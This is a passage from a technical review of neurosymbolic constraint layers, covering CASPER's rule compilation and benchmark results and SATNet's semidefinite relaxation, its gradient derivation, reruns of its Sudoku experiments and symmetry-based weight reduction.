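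These steps use an inference rule called signed resolution. After compilation, any legal choice for the earlier variables leaves at least one legal value for the next, so CASPER never has to revise a choice. Konathala and colleagues prove that its output always satisfies the compiled rules.

CASPER can also run during training, but each correction removes part of the gradient. In the color example, the first two outputs depend only on the sum of 0.3 and 0.5, so the loss on the output can't train the network to divide that 0.8 correctly between the two colors. Konathala and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the distance between the network's prediction and the corrected one, which pushes yellow up and the competing color down. Results on the Warcraft maps were about one percentage point worse without this penalty.

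### The cost of compiling the rules

With n variables, r clauses and at most k values per variable, compilation takes time proportional to (r + n) × k^(w+1) in the worst case. The conflict width, w, is the largest number of earlier variables that any one variable shares a clause with, including clauses added during compilation. In the three-image example, w is 2. In a chain where each variable affects only the next, w is 1 however long the chain is.

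Sudoku is much worse because each cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, so the last cell in any ordering has 20 earlier neighbors. That makes w at least 20 and k^(w+1) at least 9²¹, or about 10²⁰.

Rules about neighboring tiles on a Warcraft map cause a similar problem, because w grows with the width of the map. Konathala and colleagues avoided this by describing a path as a sequence of steps. One variable records the tile occupied at each step, and the next step must go to a neighboring tile, so w is 1. These rules allow a path to cross itself, so a separate procedure removes any loops afterward.

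Even with this description, compilation for 30-by-30 maps took 32.1 hours. Removing tiles that the route could not occupy at a given step, either because they were too far away or because the number of moves was odd instead of even, cut this to 968 seconds. Konathala and colleagues describe CASPER as needing no problem-specific engineering beyond the rules themselves. That is fair in a limited sense, but finding a workable way to write the rules took a lot of ingenuity here.

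### Results on larger maps and sums

On 30-by-30 maps, DeepProbLog, SPL and CCN+ all took longer than the limit of five seconds per training example. The table shows percentages of all test maps for the methods that finished, except one approximate method that did no better than the plain network.

| Method | Valid paths | Minimum-cost paths | Within 10% of the minimum cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
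| ResNet-18 alone | 6.4 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| CTSketch | 6.1 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| CASPER in training only | 9.4 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| CASPER at inference only | 100 | 11.5 | 39.7 |
| CASPER in both | 100 | 12.1 | 40.5 |

As on the smaller maps, nearly all the benefit comes from enforcing the rules at inference. CASPER more than doubles the share of minimum-cost paths, but about 88% of its paths are valid but not minimum-cost.

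The main obstacle seems to be the network's estimates, not CASPER's way of choosing steps. One variant of the system found minimum-cost paths on about 7% of maps. When Konathala and colleagues ran an exact search over that variant's network probabilities, it succeeded on only 6.3%. That search considered only moves down and to the right, so the evidence isn't conclusive. The researchers left out systems in which the network predicts the cost of each tile and a conventional program finds the shortest path, since these solve a different learning problem, but they call this approach a strong alternative for maps.

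The comparison with SPL on 12-by-12 maps is less clear. Konathala and colleagues report that SPL timed out on these maps too, although Ahmed and colleagues got 78.2% of paths exactly right with it. The two papers describe paths differently, and only the newer one has the five-second limit. CASPER got 73.9% exactly right, starting from a slightly better baseline than SPL did (58.5% against 55.0%). CASPER clearly handles larger maps, but these results don't show that it is more accurate than SPL on small ones. CASPER and CCN+ both produced only valid paths, but CASPER found a minimum-cost path on 78.7% of maps, compared with 74.2% for CCN+. CASPER also trained faster, taking 12 seconds for each pass through the training data, compared with 203 for CCN+.

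Konathala and colleagues also tested CASPER on sums of handwritten digits. The training data labeled every digit as well as the total, unlike in the tests of A-NeSI and CTSketch described earlier. One part of the network read the digits, another predicted the total directly, and the rule required the two to agree. With 16 digits, the network alone read 98.8% of digits correctly but got only 4.3% of totals right. Applying CASPER at inference raised the accuracy on totals to 84.0%, and using it in training too raised it to 85.8%.

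Simply adding up the predicted digits would have given about the same accuracy, because a classifier that is 98.9% accurate on single digits reads all 16 correctly about 84% of the time. The sums are more useful as a test of scale. DeepProbLog, SPL and CCN+ timed out at 16 digits, while CASPER reached 1,024 digits at 240 seconds per pass through the data, about as long as CTSketch took. At that length, CASPER got 2.4% of totals right and CTSketch got 2.3%.

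### Masking doubtful cells in Sudoku

For Sudoku, Konathala and colleagues added CASPER to a pipeline that Cornelio, Stuehmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The pipeline has four parts:

1. A convolutional network reads the clue images.
2. A board solver, which is a small transformer network, predicts probabilities for the digits in all 81 cells.
3. A masking network blanks out the cells that are probably wrong.
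4. A symbolic solver written in Prolog refills the blanks using the rules of Sudoku.

The symbolic solver can't reach the right answer if the mask leaves a wrong digit on the board. But if the mask removes too many correct digits, the puzzle may have more than one solution. Konathala and colleagues trained the mask to predict which cells were right. Because fewer than 10% of cells were wrong, they gave those cells 20 times the weight. The board solver and the mask also cover the clue cells, so the pipeline can correct digits that the first network misread.

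CASPER adjusts the board solver's output before it reaches the mask. The table gives percentages for 500 test boards from the SATNet dataset. A-NeSI and CTSketch used the rules to train the networks but did not enforce them on the board solver's output.

| Method | Boards right before masking | Misread clues corrected | Boards right after the full pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-NeSI | 18.9 | 89.5 | 70.0 |
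| CTSketch | 25.2 | 88.2 | 81.0 |
| CASPER | 66.0 | 94.2 | 84.7 |

CASPER's large lead before masking shrank to 3.7 points after the full pipeline, because the symbolic solver repaired many of the same errors. The pattern was similar when Konathala and colleagues replaced the board solver with Qwen2.5-14B, a language model they had fine-tuned on Sudoku. CASPER then led CTSketch by 65.3% to 25.4% before masking, but only by 81.8% to 80.0% after the full pipeline.

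All of these scores are below the 92.33% that Mulamba and colleagues achieved with an exact solver and their weaker digit classifier. Exact search still looks better for a puzzle of this size.

### Why a guarantee can coexist with a score of 66%

CASPER's layer guarantees outputs that obey the rules compiled into it, but it doesn't guarantee a legal Sudoku board, because compiling the rules for the whole board is intractable. Konathala and colleagues therefore applied it separately to each of the 27 groups (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes). Each correction removes duplicates from one group but can create one in another. For example, changing a 3 to a 5 may fix a row but duplicate a 5 already in the column.

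Even a guarantee that the whole board obeys the rules would not make every answer correct. If the first network misreads a clue, the resulting puzzle may still have a legal solution, but not the right one. Similarly, in the Warcraft results, 100% of paths were valid but only 12.1% were optimal.

Konathala and colleagues warn that such errors may go unnoticed because every output looks valid. They add that CASPER enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. One use they have in mind is recommending combinations of medicines. A constraint layer could rule out every pair known to be dangerous together and still recommend a drug that does nothing for the patient's illness.

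### Returning conflicts to a vision-language model

A solver can also identify the conflicts in the network's answer and leave the network to correct them. Orvalho and colleagues did this with GPT-5.5 and two other vision-language models, using the partial MAXSAT method described earlier. The system returns the rejected digits as text and as highlighted cells in the image. The model then tries again until it solves the puzzle, repeats the same wrong placement ten times or reaches a 30-minute limit.

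Each model attempted the same 200 puzzles, proposing either a whole board or one digit at a time. The table compares this feedback with telling the model only whether its answer was valid.

| Puzzles solved | GPT-5.5 | Molmo2 | Qwen3-VL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole board, validity only | 45 | 17 | 10 |
| Whole board, conflicts identified | 73 | 28 | 13 |
| One digit at a time, validity only | 21 | 5 | 2 |
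| One digit at a time, conflicts identified | 44 | 11 | 6 |

Identifying the conflicts helped in every case. When proposing whole boards, GPT-5.5 went from solving 35 to 52 of the 100 easier puzzles and from 10 to 21 of the 100 harder ones. Proposing one digit at a time worked worse, even though the solver checked every digit. The time limit may be part of the reason, since this approach needs a separate response for each blank cell, and on average only 52.2% of the cells on GPT-5.5's final boards were right.

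Unlike a constraint layer, this method doesn't force the model to accept a correction, and GPT-5.5 still failed on 127 of the 200 puzzles. The feedback can also be misleading. When a row has two 3s, as in the earlier example, the rules alone don't determine which 3 is wrong, so the solver may reject the correct one and keep the mistake.

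## How the SATNet layer computes and passes back gradients

In all the systems described in detail so far, a person or a language model writes the rules. SATNet instead starts with a matrix of random numbers, which training has to turn into rules. This requires a solver whose answer changes smoothly with both the rules and the clues. Wang and colleagues built one by replacing MAXSAT with a geometric problem about unit vectors.

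Most of SATNet's geometry comes from earlier work. *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* (Goemans and Williamson, 1995) used unit vectors to approximate hard discrete problems, including MAXSAT with two literals per clause (a literal is a variable or its negation). *The Mixing method* (Wang, Chang and Kolter, 2017) introduced a fast way to solve such vector problems and extended the approach to clauses of any length. SATNet added the ability to learn the clauses by passing gradients through the solver.

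### From clauses to a quadratic score

Write true as +1 and false as −1. Let sⱼᵢ be +1 if variable i appears in clause j, −1 if it appears there negated, and 0 if it doesn't appear. MAXSAT looks for the values vᵢ that maximize

Σⱼ ORᵢ [ sⱼᵢ vᵢ > 0 ]

where the "or" counts as 1 when true and 0 when false.

An "or" has no useful gradient. Wang and Kolter (2018), in *Low-rank semidefinite programming for the MAX2SAT problem*, derive a substitute that contains only products of two variables. For a clause with L literals it is

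loss = [ (Σᵢ sⱼᵢ vᵢ − 1)² − (L − 1)² ] / 4L

If no literal is true, the sum is −L and the loss is 1. If exactly one literal or every literal is true, the loss is 0. When every clause has two literals, these are the only cases, so the total loss equals the number of broken clauses.

For longer clauses, the loss is negative when more than one but not all of the literals are true. For example, the Sudoku clause that requires a cell to hold at least one of nine digits has a loss of 0 when one literal is true and about −1.78 when five are. The loss therefore rewards a cell for holding several digits at once, and other clauses have to outweigh that reward.

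### Unit vectors and the truth direction

The numbers +1 and −1 are the two unit vectors on a line. Goemans and Williamson's relaxation lets each variable be any unit vector in k dimensions. An extra unit vector, t, marks the truth direction. A variable is true if its vector equals t, false if it equals −t, and undecided if it is perpendicular to t. The vector t replaces the constant 1 in the loss above, so its coefficient is −1 in every clause.

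After dropping the constants, the relaxed problem is

minimize ⟨SᵀS, VᵀV⟩, with every column of V of length 1

The columns of V are t, v₁, …, vₙ, and S has one row per clause and one column per vector. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products, which gives the sum over all rows j of |Σᵢ sⱼᵢ vᵢ|². Each row of S defines a weighted sum of the vectors, and the solver rotates the vectors to minimize the total squared length of these sums.

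For hand-written clauses, each row of S also has to be divided by √(4L). Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet* that a learned layer does not need this scaling, since training can give the weights any size.

These are the sizes in the layer that Wang and colleagues used for 9 by 9 Sudoku:

| Symbol | Meaning | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n | Variables: 729 for the board and 300 auxiliary | 1,029 |
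| m | Rows of S, the layer's "clauses" | 600 |
| k | Dimensions of each vector | about 46 |
| S | Learned weights | 600 × 1,030 |
| V | Vectors, including t | 46 × 1,030 |

To get back from vectors to true and false, Goemans and Williamson cut the space with a random flat plane through the origin (a hyperplane). A variable becomes true if its vector is on the same side of the plane as t. The plane separates two vectors with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by π, so

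P(variable i is true) = 1 − angle/π = arccos(−vᵢ·t)/π

For example, a vector at 45 degrees to t has a probability of 0.75. During training, SATNet outputs this probability instead of drawing a plane, so the output stays smooth. At test time, it can output the probability, apply a threshold, or draw many planes and keep the best-scoring assignment.

### Why 46 dimensions are enough

Let X = VᵀV be the matrix of all inner products between the vectors. The problem is a semidefinite program (SDP) in X. The objective is linear and the permitted matrices form a convex set, so every local optimum is also global. But its size makes it hard to solve. X has over a million entries for the Sudoku layer, and Wang and Kolter give the running time of standard solvers as around n⁶.

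Storing V instead of X saves a lot of space if k is small, but a small k might exclude the best solution. Barvinok and Pataki proved in the 1990s that it doesn't, provided k is at least about √(2n). The argument is mostly counting:

1. Suppose an optimal set of n vectors spans r dimensions. A symmetric r by r matrix describes a way of stretching that space, and it has r(r + 1)/2 free numbers.
2. Keeping all n vectors at length 1 imposes n conditions on those numbers. If r(r + 1)/2 is greater than n, at least one stretch satisfies them all.
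3. The objective changes at a constant rate along this stretch. The rate must be zero, because otherwise going one way or the other would improve on the optimum.
4. The stretch can therefore continue, at no cost, until the vectors collapse into fewer dimensions.

Repeating this gives an optimal solution with r(r + 1)/2 at most n, so r is below √(2n). For the 1,030 vectors in the Sudoku layer, some optimal solution needs at most 44 dimensions. SATNet sets k to √(2n) + 1, or about 46.

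### The forward pass

The solver is the mixing method with some of the vectors held fixed. It improves one vector at a time. The only part of the objective that depends on vₒ is proportional to vₒ·gₒ, where

gₒ = Σ cₒⱼ vⱼ (over all j except o), and cₒⱼ = sₒ·sⱼ

Here sₒ is the column of S for variable o, so each cₒⱼ is an entry of C = SᵀS. The unit vector with the smallest inner product with gₒ points in the direction opposite to gₒ, which gives the update vₒ = −gₒ/|gₒ|. This update has no step size to tune and never makes the objective worse.

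The whole forward pass is as follows:

1. Convert each input probability z into a vector, v = −cos(πz) t + sin(πz) r, where r is a random unit vector perpendicular to t. This gives t for z = 1, −t for z = 0, and r for z = 0.5.
2. Give every other variable a random unit vector.
3. Compute Ω = VSᵀ, which stores the current mixture for each row of S.
4. For each output variable in turn, compute gₒ = Ωsₒ − |sₒ|²vₒ, replace vₒ with −gₒ/|gₒ|, and add (new vₒ − old vₒ)sₒᵀ to Ω.
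5. Repeat step 4 until the vectors hardly move.
6. Output arccos(−vₒ·t)/π for each output variable.

The input vectors and t stay fixed. Fixing t loses no generality, because rotating all the vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged. In step 1, Wang and colleagues take a random unit vector and subtract its component along t. The result is slightly shorter than unit length, so an implementation based on the formula needs to rescale it.

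Each update in step 4 takes about mk multiplications to find gₒ and as many again to correct Ω. A sweep over all the variables therefore takes time proportional to nmk, which is about 28 million for the Sudoku layer. Wang and colleagues report needing only a few sweeps in practice. The vectors must be updated one at a time, but a graphics processor (GPU) can split the work within each update. In preliminary benchmarks, the GPU version was up to 18 to 30 times faster than a parallel CPU version. Wang and colleagues released the code as a Python package called satnet.

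*Learning Symmetric Rules with SATNet* (Lim, Oh and Yang, 2022) writes the layer entirely in terms of C, which makes the formulas shorter. Its MAXSAT example sets C to −SᵀS. Readers comparing the two papers need to account for this sign, because minimizing with it would make the mixtures longer instead of shorter.

### One clause by hand

For the single clause (a or b), with a as the input and b as the output, S has one row, with −1 for t and +1 for both a and b. Then g = a − t, and the update points b in the direction of t − a.

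- If a is false, its vector is −t. Then t − a = 2t, so b ends up at t and is true with probability 1.
- If a has probability 0.5, its vector is perpendicular to t. Then t − a is at 45 degrees to t, and b has a probability of 0.75.
- If a is true, its vector is t and g is zero. There is no direction to move in, so b stays wherever its random start put it.

For any probability p below 1, the same geometry gives P(b) = 1 − p/2, which is sensible. With probability 1 − p, a is false and b must be true. With probability p, a is true and b could be either, so a fair guess for the probability of b is one half. The total is (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2. Larger sets of clauses don't reduce to ordinary probability so neatly.

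The third case also matches the logic, since the clause is already satisfied when a is true and nothing determines b. But the output is then a random number between 0 and 1, even though the formula approaches 0.5 as p approaches 1. In a real layer, b usually appears in many other rows that influence its value.

### The backward pass

The backward pass computes the gradients of the loss ℓ with respect to the weights S and the input probabilities from the digit network.

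Wang and colleagues compute the gradients by differentiating the point at which the forward pass's updates stop. The earlier OptNet layer also differentiates the solution of an optimization problem, in its case a quadratic program. An alternative, called unrolling, is to record every update and run backpropagation through the whole list, but this uses a lot of memory.

When the forward pass has converged, every output vector satisfies vₒ = −gₒ/|gₒ|. Suppose a weight or an input changes slightly. Each output vector then shifts by a small amount dvₒ, and because the vectors depend on each other, all the shifts have to be consistent:

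|gₒ| dvₒ = −Pₒ ( Σ cₒⱼ dvⱼ + ξₒ ), summing over the other outputs j

The term ξₒ is the direct effect of the change on gₒ, with the output vectors held fixed. The matrix Pₒ = I − vₒvₒᵀ removes the part of a change that lies along vₒ, because vₒ has fixed length and can only change direction.

Solving these equations separately for each of the 618,000 weights would be hopeless. Fortunately, the loss needs only one weighted sum of the shifts, and a single solution of a related system covers every weight and input. Theorem 1 in Wang and colleagues' paper gives it as

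vec(U) = [ P ((C_O + D) ⊗ Iₖ) P ]† vec(∂ℓ/∂V_O)

U has a column uₒ for each output. C_O is the part of C that links outputs to each other, with zeros on its diagonal. D has the lengths |gₒ| on its diagonal, and P collects the matrices Pₒ. The symbol ⊗ Iₖ applies the same numbers to each of the k coordinates, and "vec" stacks the columns of a matrix into one list. The symbol † is the pseudoinverse, which handles the directions that P removes.

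A typical Sudoku board has about 45 blank cells, or 403 variables, plus the 300 auxiliary ones. The matrix in square brackets would therefore have more than 32,000 rows and columns. The layer never builds it. A second coordinate descent, almost identical to the forward one, finds U column by column:

1. Convert the gradient for each output probability into one for its vector: ∂ℓ/∂vₒ = (∂ℓ/∂zₒ) t / (π sin(πzₒ)).
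2. Start with every uₒ at zero.
3. For each output in turn, set uₒ = Pₒ( ∂ℓ/∂vₒ − Σ cₒⱼuⱼ ) / |gₒ|, again summing over the other outputs.
4. Repeat step 3 until U settles. Storing Ψ = Σ uₒsₒᵀ and correcting it after each update keeps the cost of a sweep at nmk, as before.
5. Compute the gradient for the weights, ∂ℓ/∂S = −ΨᵀV − ΩᵀU, with zeros in the columns of U for t and the inputs.
6. Compute the gradient for each input vector, ∂ℓ/∂vᵢ = −Ψsᵢ, and take its inner product with ∂vᵢ/∂zᵢ = π( sin(πzᵢ) t + cos(πzᵢ) r ) to get the gradient for the input probability.

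The denominator in step 1 approaches zero as an output approaches 0 or 1, but the part of t that remains after the projection Pₒ shrinks at the same rate, which limits the harm. Code still has to avoid dividing by zero when an output is exactly 0 or 1.

If the loss also depends directly on an input probability, step 6 must add that direct gradient. Visual Sudoku should have no such term, since the loss is meant to cover only the blank cells.

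The formulas assume that the forward pass has converged. If it stops early, the layer computes the gradient for a solution it hasn't quite reached.

### Gradients for one clause

The clause (a or b) with p = 0.5 is a good test case for code. It has only one output, so it needs no sweeps. Step 1 gives ∂P(b)/∂v_b = 0.45t. Removing the part along v_b leaves a vector of length 0.318, and dividing by |g| = √2 gives u_b a length of 0.225. The final derivative of P(b) with respect to p is −0.5, which matches P(b) = 1 − p/2.

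If the label is "b is false", the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.25 and its derivative with respect to p is −2. Training correctly raises p, because the clause then requires a to be true. If the label is "b is true", the derivative is about +0.67 and training lowers p. This has no logical basis, since a true b satisfies the clause whatever a is. It happens because the layer's output for b is more confident when a is false.

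Training also changes the weights, which is how the layer learns rules. The derivative of P(b) is −0.16 with respect to a's weight, −0.16 with respect to t's weight, and zero with respect to b's own weight, whose size cancels when the update divides by |g|. A label of "b is true" therefore makes a's weight smaller and t's weight more negative. Enough of these labels would turn the rule (a or b) into the rule (b), while examples in which b is false push the weights in the opposite direction.

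The case in which a is true also causes a problem in the backward pass, which divides by |g|. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the derivative for a's weight becomes about 64 times larger. An output that the rules barely determine can therefore affect the weights very strongly.

### Rows and auxiliary variables

The user chooses the number of rows, m, and the number of auxiliary variables before training. The Sudoku layer has 600 rows, far fewer than the 8,829 clauses in Lynce and Ouaknine's encoding. Training doesn't restrict the weights to −1, 0 and +1, so one row can represent several clauses. Wang and colleagues recommend a low m because it limits overfitting.

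Auxiliary variables let the layer express rules that it otherwise couldn't. Consider "exclusive or", in which c is true if exactly one of a and b is true. Written as clauses, it is

(a or b or not c), (a or not b or c), (not a or b or c), (not a or not b or not c)

Li and colleagues show that for these clauses SᵀS is 4 times the identity matrix. The objective then has the same value for every arrangement of the vectors, so the solver can't use the correct clauses to favor assignments that follow the rule. An assignment that follows the rule has a loss of 0 on each of the four clauses. An assignment that violates it breaks one clause, which adds a loss of 1, but has two true literals in each of the other three, which contribute −1/3 each, so its total loss is also 0.

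Different weights wouldn't help, because the objective depends only on pairs of vectors. Any two of a, b, c and t agree in exactly two of the four assignments that follow the rule, and in exactly two of the four that violate it. The average score is therefore the same for both groups, whatever the weights are.

One auxiliary variable, d, solves the problem with a single row:

a + b − c − 2d − t

With true as +1 and false as −1, this is zero only if c is correct and d means "a and b are both true". If c is wrong, the mixture has a length of at least 2. The variable d works like the carry when adding two binary digits, where a + b = c + 2d. The row also works for unit vectors, because if a and b are definitely true or false, the mixture has zero length only when c and d both have the right value. Li and colleagues prove that pairwise scores can express any rule in propositional logic, given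 enough auxiliary variables.

Chang and colleagues describe auxiliary variables as inputs that don't come from an earlier layer, while Li and colleagues describe them as outputs excluded from the loss. The second description fits the example, because d has to change with a and b. In code, auxiliary variables start with random values and go through the same updates as the other outputs, but they have no labels.

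Adding auxiliary variables doesn't always help. Chang and colleagues tested a simple task in which a network reads one handwritten digit and a SATNet layer matches it to one of ten output variables. Training failed when m was too low, and also when there were too many auxiliary variables for a given m. Their explanation is that variables unrelated to the input fill most of the rows. This explanation would be clearer if the auxiliary vectors were fixed, but many adjustable vectors could also settle mostly in response to each other and outweigh the ten that carry the digit.

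### What the convergence proofs cover

Wang and colleagues describe SATNet's updates as provably reaching the global optimum of the relaxed problem. The proofs in the 2017 paper are a little narrower than that. There, Wang and colleagues prove the following for the plain update, v = −g/|g|:

- The objective keeps falling and the vectors approach a critical point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement. This assumes that |g| never gets too close to zero.
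- If k is greater than √(2n), then for almost every matrix C all the non-optimal critical points are unstable, so the updates tend to move away from them.

This leaves a small chance of jumping straight onto a bad critical point. The researchers rule this out, and so prove full convergence, only for a more cautious update that moves v a small step away from g and then rescales v. SATNet uses the plain update, but the researchers report never seeing a bad jump or a vanishing |g| in practice.

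The words "almost every" are also necessary. *The Burer-Monteiro SDP method can fail even above the Barvinok-Pataki bound* (O'Carroll, Srinivas and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) constructs matrices for which the low-rank problem has false minima even when k is as high as n/2. In these examples the vectors sit in opposite pairs along perpendicular axes. The pushes on each vector cancel, so no small move improves the objective, although a better arrangement exists. Earlier work had already ruled out false minima for k above n/2, but exceeding that threshold in the Sudoku layer would require more than 515 dimensions instead of 46, and about eleven times as much computation.

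Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover the Sudoku layer. With 600 rows and 1,030 columns, S can produce only a negligible fraction of all possible matrices C, and a result that holds for almost every matrix can fail for every matrix in that fraction. The counting argument for k also weakens when the inputs are uncertain, because their vectors then point in various fixed directions, and a stretch of the space has to preserve the angles between them as well as their lengths. The evidence for the solver's reliability therefore comes mainly from experience, though none of this suggests that it often fails.

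### The gap between the relaxed and the discrete problem

Even an optimal solution to the relaxed problem may not round to the best true/false assignment. Goemans and Williamson bounded the loss from rounding. If two vectors are at an angle θ, a term that rewards a difference between them adds (1 − cos θ)/2 to the relaxed score, and a random plane separates them with probability θ/π. This probability is always at least 0.878 times the term's relaxed score, with the lowest ratio at about 134 degrees. The score for a two-literal clause is a sum of such terms and similar ones that reward agreement, so on average rounding satisfies at least 87.8% as many clauses as the best possible assignment.

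That guarantee applies to clauses with two literals. For clauses of any length, Goemans and Williamson proved a guarantee of only 75.8%, using a different relaxation and a mixture of three rounding methods. SATNet's learned weights have no such guarantee because they aren't clauses.

A guarantee of 87.8% wouldn't be much use for Sudoku anyway, because more than 1,000 of the 8,829 clauses could still be broken, and a single broken clause makes the board invalid. Typical results are much better than the worst case. On 525 problems from a 2016 MAXSAT competition, the mixing method with rounding satisfied on average 97.8% as many clauses as the best assignment, usually within seconds. At that rate, about 190 Sudoku clauses would still be broken.

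Unlike SATNet, solvers that must give exact answers add a search to the relaxation. Wang and Kolter used branch and bound, which fixes variables one at a time and uses the relaxed score to rule out groups of assignments. With rounding and this basic pruning, the solver typically searched about 10,000 partial assignments for problems with 120 variables and two-literal clauses.

The SATNet layer can still solve Sudoku because it doesn't have to use hand-written clauses. Training compares the relaxed answer with the correct board and changes the weights until the two agree. The weights only need to make the relaxed problem give the right digits, so they don't have to work as clauses in any other solver. The method isn't exact, however. Li and colleagues traced some of SATNet's wrong Sudoku answers to cases where the layer had missed the best solution to its own learned rules.

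## Learning puzzle rules from symbolic examples

Wang and colleagues first tested SATNet on the parity of bit strings and on Sudoku, with inputs given as true or false values instead of images. Any failure therefore had to come from the layer itself.

### Parity

The parity of a bit string is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A program can compute it by keeping a running answer that flips whenever the next bit is 1. Each step is an "exclusive or" of the running answer and the next bit.

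Wang and colleagues built the same chain out of SATNet layers. A string of L bits needs L − 1 layers, all sharing one set of weights. The first layer takes the first two bits, and each later layer takes the previous layer's output and the next bit. The only label is the parity of the whole string, so training provides no labels for the outputs of the intermediate layers.

This makes the task hard because a nearly correct rule can be barely more accurate than guessing. Suppose the shared layer makes independent errors on 10% of its steps. After 39 steps, enough to process 40 bits, the final answer is right 50.01% of the time. With errors on 1% of steps, it is right 73% of the time.

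SATNet still learned the rule from 9,000 training strings. Its error on 1,000 new strings reached zero within 20 epochs (passes through the training data), for both 20-bit and 40-bit strings. An LSTM, a standard type of recurrent network, had an error rate of 0.476 at best after 100 epochs, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. SATNet can't have memorized the answers, since 9,000 strings are less than 1% of all 20-bit strings and a negligible share of all 40-bit strings.

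The chain helped SATNet a lot by reducing the task to a single rule relating two input bits to one output bit. The LSTM also reads one bit at a time and reuses its weights, but it has to learn that a single bit of memory is enough.

Li and colleagues, who studied the rules in SATNet's weights, repeated the parity test, and SATNet again got every test string right. It also perfectly learned two similar tasks, adding binary numbers and counting how often a symbol appears in a stream of 40, modulo 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each counting dataset had only 1,000 examples, including the test examples.

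### Sudoku from solved boards

The Sudoku layer had 600 rows and 300 auxiliary variables. It received each board as a flat list of bits, along with a mask of the clue cells. It solved 95.0% of the test boards after 22 epochs, which took 37 minutes on one graphics card, and 98.3% after 100 epochs, which took just under three hours.

Wang and colleagues compared SATNet with two ten-layer convolutional networks, one of which also received the mask. In a second version of the experiment, they shuffled the 729 bits of every board in the same way and retrained all the networks. The table shows the percentage of boards solved.

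| Network | Original, training | Original, test | Scrambled, training | Scrambled, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 72.6 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolutional, with mask | 91.4 | 15.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| SATNet | 99.8 | 98.3 | 99.7 | 98.3 |

On the original boards, the convolutional networks memorized much of the training set but generalized poorly to new puzzles. They were fairly weak baselines. Chang and colleagues cite a purely neural approach that solved 70.0% of thirty test games after training on a million boards, so 9,000 boards may be too few for this kind of network. Networks designed for relational reasoning were also already doing much better. The comparison is good evidence that SATNet needs little data, but not that ordinary networks can't learn Sudoku.

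On 4 by 4 boards, SATNet solved every test board after two epochs, and the convolutional networks nearly matched it, reaching 93% without the mask and 99% with it. OptNet did about as well as SATNet but took 12 minutes to train for 20 epochs, while SATNet took two minutes. On 9 by 9 boards, OptNet made little progress even after a few days.

### What the scrambling test shows

Scrambling destroys the layout of the board. Bits that described neighboring cells may end up far apart, and a human player could no longer make sense of the puzzle. All the logical relationships remain, but they now hold between different positions in the list. Wang and colleagues conclude from SATNet's unchanged score that it learns these relationships.

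The test rules out that SATNet was relying on the board's layout, as the convolutional networks were, but it does not show that SATNet learned the rules. Each bit in SATNet is a column of weights, and the solver makes no use of which columns are next to each other. A scrambled puzzle is therefore the same problem with the variables renamed, and the equal score is expected from this design. A fully connected network would also be unaffected by the order of its inputs, whether or not it had learned any rules.

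The score on 1,000 new boards is better evidence that the layer learned the rules. In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) add another useful check by relabelling the digits and testing a layer that had already finished training. Its performance was identical. Since the weights stayed fixed this time, the layer must process all nine digits in nearly the same way.

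### Reruns and a rule in the readout

Several groups have since trained SATNet on symbolic Sudoku again. Most of their scores are slightly below the original one:

| Researchers | Boards solved (%) | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | 98.3 | Original result |
| Chang and colleagues | 97.6 | Average of 10 runs |
| Topan and colleagues | 96.6 | Average of 5 runs |
| Lim and colleagues | 97.9 | Average of 10 runs, using the best epoch of each |
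| Li and colleagues | 88.3 | Different readout |

Chang and colleagues got the same 97.6% when they excluded the clue cells from the loss. The label leakage they found in visual Sudoku therefore doesn't affect the symbolic result.

Li and colleagues got the low score in the last row when they changed how the layer's probabilities were turned into digits. They say the original experiment implicitly made exactly one of each cell's nine variables true. They dropped this rule and compared each variable with a threshold separately.

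Suppose the layer assigns a probability of 0.45 to a 3 in some cell and less than 0.1 to every other digit. A readout that must choose one digit picks the 3. A threshold of 0.5 leaves the cell empty, so the whole board counts as wrong. The same threshold would put two digits in a cell with 0.8 for a 3 and 0.6 for a 5.

So the original system did contain one Sudoku rule, that each cell holds one digit, although Wang and colleagues describe it as having no Sudoku knowledge. Judging by the other scores, the rule added roughly eight to ten percentage points, but those scores come from separate training runs. The flaw seems minor in practice because anyone using the system would know this rule, and the readout had no information about rows, columns or boxes.

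Fewer clues are a bigger problem. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* lists scores of 95.1% to 99.8% for SATNet on the original dataset, but only about 86% on boards with 17 clues. (The 99.8% matches the training accuracy in the original paper, so it may not be a test score.)

Wrong clues reduce SATNet's accuracy even more. Topan and colleagues changed one clue in each test board to an incorrect digit. SATNet's score fell from 96.6% to 3.2% when the altered puzzle still had a solution, and to zero when it didn't. They also added a "proofreader", an extra linear layer that adjusts the inputs before they reach SATNet. It raised the score on correct clues to 97.1% but made the results with wrong clues slightly worse.

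### From 618,000 weights to 18

The Sudoku layer has 618,000 weights, which is a lot for a game with such short rules. Lim and colleagues reduced the number with SymSATNet, a version of SATNet that uses the symmetries of the rules.

A symmetry here is a rearrangement that turns every legal board into another legal board. Sudoku has several kinds:

- relabelling the nine digits
- reordering the three rows within a band (a horizontal group of three rows), or reordering the three bands
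- doing the same with columns and stacks (vertical groups of three columns)

Together these give about 610 billion symmetries, and each one is a permutation of the 729 variables. SymSATNet requires the layer's objective, ⟨C, VᵀV⟩, to keep the same value under all of them. This restricts the weight matrix C as follows:

1. A permutation g reorders the columns of V, which are the variables' vectors. Their lengths stay the same.
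2. The objective becomes ⟨gᵀCg, VᵀV⟩.
3. This equals the original objective for every V if gᵀCg = C.
4. Multiplying both sides by g gives Cg = gC, so C must commute with every permutation in the group.

The weight in C between two variables must equal the weight between the two variables that g moves them to. If three variables were completely interchangeable, for example, C would have one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else, giving it two free numbers instead of the six in an ordinary symmetric 3 by 3 matrix.

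For Sudoku, take the variables "cell X holds digit a" and "cell Y holds digit b". Their weight can depend only on whether

- X and Y are in the same row, in different rows of one band, or in different bands
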